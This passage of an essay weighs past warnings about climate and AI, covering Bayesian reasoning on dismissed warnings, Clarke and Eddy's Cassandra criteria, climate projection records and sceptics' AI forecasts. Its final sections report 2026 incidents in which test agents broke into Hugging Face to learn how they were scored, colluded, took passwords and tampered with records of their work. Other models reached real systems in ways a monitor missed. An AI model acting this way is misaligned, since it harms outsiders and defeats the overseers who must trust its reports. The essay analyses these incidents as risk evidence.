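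Suppose people later remember 40 of the 80 sound warnings they dismissed, but only 8 of the 810 unsound ones. Five in six of the dismissed warnings they remember were sound, compared with about one in eleven of all the warnings they dismissed.

Bayes' rule gives the general result. The odds that a warning is sound, after people have dismissed it, are the earlier odds multiplied by

(share of sound warnings dismissed) / (share of unsound warnings dismissed).

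Dismissal is evidence that a warning is right only if this ratio is above 1, meaning audiences reject sound warnings more often than unsound ones. That could happen where a rich industry pays people to cast doubt on sound research, as tobacco companies did, but an industry has reason to fight unsound warnings too. The percentages here are invented, and nobody has the complete list of warnings needed to measure the real ones.

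It matters more who dismissed the warning, and how.

| Who dismisses it | Share of sound warnings dismissed | Share of unsound warnings dismissed | Chance it is right, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary audience | 80% | 90% | 9% |
| Critics who study the argument closely | 20% | 90% | 2% |
| Critics who never engage with the argument | 95% | 95% | 10% |

If critics reject nearly every warning of a certain kind without examining it, their rejection is not evidence for or against it. Learning that they do this is a reason to return to 10 per cent, but not to go higher. Many AI researchers seem to belong in the last row. Krueger remembered colleagues who did not know the arguments they rejected, many of the people Gates interviewed had never heard of alignment, and Etzioni's poll was about dates, not danger.

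Dismissal becomes more informative when able critics look hard for a flaw and fail to find one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 warnings are sound, and such critics would find a fatal flaw in 70 per cent of the unsound warnings and wrongly think they had found one in 5 per cent of the sound ones. They would find no fatal flaw in 95 sound and 270 unsound warnings, so the chance that one of these is right would be 26 per cent, up from 10 per cent. Charney's group made such a search for carbon dioxide in 1979. The nearest equivalent for AI was the AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009, which called the radical outcomes unlikely but published almost none of its reasoning.

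### Clarke and Eddy's criteria

Richard Clarke, who coined the term "first occurrence syndrome", wrote *Warnings* (2017) with R. P. Eddy, another former National Security Council official. They wanted a way to recognise a sound warning before the disaster. They studied "Cassandras", people whose correct warnings officials had ignored, and applied the lessons to warnings that had not yet been proved right or wrong. These included warnings from James Hansen, the NASA climate scientist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI.

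The book has about two dozen criteria in four groups, covering the warning itself, the officials who must respond, the person giving the warning, and the critics. Clarke described the most important ones in a talk reported by MIT News. He said a credible warner is a recognised expert who has studied the subject and works from data. The warner also shows the data to other experts and asks them to "prove me wrong", and they cannot.

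| Criterion | Hansen | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised expert | Yes, he ran a NASA climate institute for three decades | Self-taught, and known mainly for this warning |
| Works from data | Yes, on temperature and ice | Mostly from argument |
| Gives others a way to prove him wrong | Yes, with published projections | Partly, since others can attack his reasoning, but he gave no dates |
| Feels personally responsible | Yes, police arrested him at climate protests | Yes, it is his life's work |
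| Nothing like it has happened before | True in recorded history | True |

Hansen does well, but the book covers a different warning from the one that made him famous. In June 1988 he told a Senate committee that he was 99 per cent certain the recent warming was not a natural variation. By 2017 he was warning that the sea might rise by several metres within 50 to 150 years, much faster than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change expected. His record on temperature is a reason to listen to him about ice sheets, but it does not show whether he is right about them. Bayesian Investor also found no sign that he used data in his account of how society would cope with flooded cities.

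Yudkowsky does badly on the criteria of expertise and data. In an article for the technology site GeekWire, Clarke and Eddy call him a "divisive figure" and ask whether he is a modern Cassandra, but don't answer the question. He told them that superintelligence might be five, forty or sixty years away, that nobody knew, and that by the time anybody did, it would be too late to act. This may be an honest admission of ignorance, but no observation in the following decades could count against it. Russell would have met the criteria much better while making much the same core argument, which is a weakness in the test because an argument's soundness doesn't depend on whether a professor makes it.

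Several of the other criteria are worse at separating sound warnings from false ones. A danger can sound outlandish, lack any precedent and fall between the responsibilities of several officials whether or not it is real. These features help explain why people ignored a sound warning, but the black-hole lawsuit had most of them too. The list also includes an off-putting personality. Joel Brenner, a former counterintelligence chief, observed at the MIT event that many Cassandras have "a special talent for burning bridges", but many people who are wrong also have it.

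The reviewer Bayesian Investor applied the book's criteria to the warnings about Bernard Madoff, the financier whose fraud collapsed in 2008 after years of such warnings. The person giving the warning scored high, the officials moderate, and the warning and its critics low, so the reviewer thought the book's advice would have given the case fairly low priority. For other warnings, including those about al-Qaeda in the late 1990s, the criteria were inconclusive. One person who warned about tsunamis in Japan persuaded officials to protect a nuclear site, while others failed. The only difference the reviewer could find was that the successful one seemed more confident, or perhaps louder.

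*Warnings* gives little space to warnings that proved wrong. Without many more of these cases, nobody can tell whether a criterion separates sound warnings from unsound ones or just describes warnings in general. A proper test would score a large set of warnings before anyone knew how they would turn out.

The book also overstates expert agreement about AI. It says that nearly every expert in the field expects an intelligence explosion within 70 years, but the reviewer puts the share below half. The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers supports the reviewer, since half of the respondents doubted the argument for such an explosion.

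### How the climate projections turned out

The case for believing the carbon dioxide warnings now rests on measurements made after the warnings. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) made the most systematic comparison of projections with those measurements in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*. They looked for every paper published before the early 1990s that gave both future temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels behind them. They found 11 papers with 14 projections, and added the main projections from the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They included papers that gave both sets of figures whether or not the projections had come true, which avoided selecting only the successful ones.

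The team compared each of the 17 projections with five temperature records, from the year of publication until 2017 or the end of the projection. It called a projection consistent if the difference between projected and observed warming was compatible with zero, given the uncertainties. Ten projections were consistent, four had projected too much warming, and three had projected too little.

A model can fail this test because its physics is wrong or because people emitted more or less than its makers assumed. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues divided each model's warming by the extra watts per square metre trapped by human activity in that model, then multiplied by 3.7 watts, their figure for a doubling of carbon dioxide. Suppose a model projected 0.9 °C of warming from 1.8 extra watts, while the world warmed by 0.6 °C from 1.2 watts. The projection was 50% too high, but both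 cases give 1.85 °C per doubling, so the model had the physics right. (This figure is lower than climate sensitivity because the oceans have not finished warming.) On this second test, 14 of the 17 passed.

In 1988, Hansen published warming projections for three emissions scenarios. The scenario he considered most plausible projected too much warming. Heat-trapping gases built up more slowly than it had assumed, partly because governments restricted CFCs. When adjusted for the actual build-up, the projection was consistent with observations. Rasool and Schneider's 1971 paper, which had contributed to the cooling scare, projected too little warming with or without this adjustment.

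Some of the successes were partly luck. Several models from the 1970s, including Broecker's, left out the delay in warming caused by the oceans, which made the modelled temperatures respond too strongly. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the warming effect too weak, and the two errors roughly cancelled. Gavin Schmidt, one of the four researchers, works at the NASA institute that produced Hansen's projections, so he had some stake in the result, but the data and code are public. On his climate science blog, RealClimate (2019), the team wrote that today's rate of warming is "pretty much what past climate models projected".

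The comparison covers only average temperature; evidence of observed harm came separately. In 2004 Peter Stott and two colleagues estimated that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of a summer like Europe's in 2003, when heat killed tens of thousands of people. The 10 feet of sea-level rise that Moynihan warned of did not happen, so step 2 of the popular argument is true of the main scientific projections but not of every warning.

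### How the sceptics' forecasts about AI turned out

Nobody can repeat that exercise for the AI warnings, because the people who gave them published almost no projections with numbers and dates. One exception was Good, who in 1965 thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and he was wrong. The sceptics were more willing to predict what machines would not do, so their record is easier to check.

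| Sceptical forecast | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Lighthill, 1973: no general-purpose AI in the twentieth century | Right |
| Ng, 2015: no realistic path from current software, and a danger perhaps centuries away | Badly wrong about the pace of progress |
| Researchers surveyed in 2016: about 34 years to match the best Putnam entrants | It took nine |
| Stanford panel, 2016: no machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" in the near future | Agents pursue a goal for days, but people set the task |
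| LeCun and Zador, 2019: machines will have no drive to dominate | Nothing has contradicted it |

Forecasts from the 2010s about AI capability did badly. Anthropic's Claude models now work alone on a single security exercise for 10 to 34 hours, and no system in 2015 could do anything similar. Forecasts about AI's motives have held up better, though the argument that people could lose control of AI never required it to have a drive to dominate. The failure of the capability forecasts removes a reason for calling the danger remote, but it shows very little about whether people can control these systems, which is what the disagreement is now about.

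### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the attack. Two of the investigators worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, a safety research group. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could pass anyway. Their reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task.

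OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were doing this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems during security exercises. According to the instructions, there was no internet connection, but a set-up mistake had left one open. In July the company had described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that their surroundings were simulated. It now concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the surroundings were real, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. It found no coordination between models, no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the exercise.

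These incidents are most directly relevant to the second step of the core argument, that objectives are hard to specify. The OpenAI agents tried to get a passing mark instead of doing the work the mark was supposed to measure. This is specification gaming, as in *CoastRunners*, but it happened on the open internet and harmed outsiders. The damage was real but limited, so the incidents are much closer to precursors than to the catastrophe in the warnings.

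They also bear on part of the third step, that many objectives reward gaining resources and control. The OpenAI agents obtained passwords, recruited one another and tampered with the records of their own work without being asked, because doing so would help with the task, much as Omohundro and Bostrom had argued. But the agents did not try to stop people from switching them off, and some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a short summary of the investigation that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The tampering was aimed at an automated scorer.

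In these incidents, designers did notice and correct the trouble, as sceptics had often said they would, but slowly. Anthropic found one of its four cases in August, though it had happened in January. The company's checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious, and a newer monitoring system would still have missed the worst case, because it also accepted the model's stated belief that nothing was real.

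Both investigations have limits. The three outsiders spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on one week of activity, and relied heavily on AI to read the records. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report, though the outsiders stood by its conclusions. Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected strongly to these terms. Anthropic was judging its own products and has since agreed to an outside investigation by METR.

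One of the forum's curators commented that people had predicted such behaviour in outline long ago, but admitted having had no accurate predictions of the details. This fairly describes how far the early argument succeeded. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. On the climate-sceptic site Watts Up With That, Worrall (2026) replied to such fears in *Why the AI Merchants of Doom are Dead Wrong* that hacking a weak computer system "does not equal global doomsday". He is right that doomsday does not follow from such a hack, but the attack can still change the odds of it.

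Suppose that before 2026 somebody considered three possibilities, and judged how likely incidents like these would be under each.

| Possibility | Chance before | Chance of such incidents | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is easy to control | 50% | 10% | 11% |
| AI often misbehaves, but people can recover | 40% | 80% | 71% |
| AI eventually escapes control | 10% | 80% | 18% |

With these invented figures, the incidents nearly rule out the first possibility, and the chance of losing control almost doubles. But the second possibility is still four times as likely as the third, because the incidents were equally likely under both.

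Evidence about more capable models would better distinguish between those two. Anthropic simulated its worst case, and the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly in this case, that the setting was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do outside a test.
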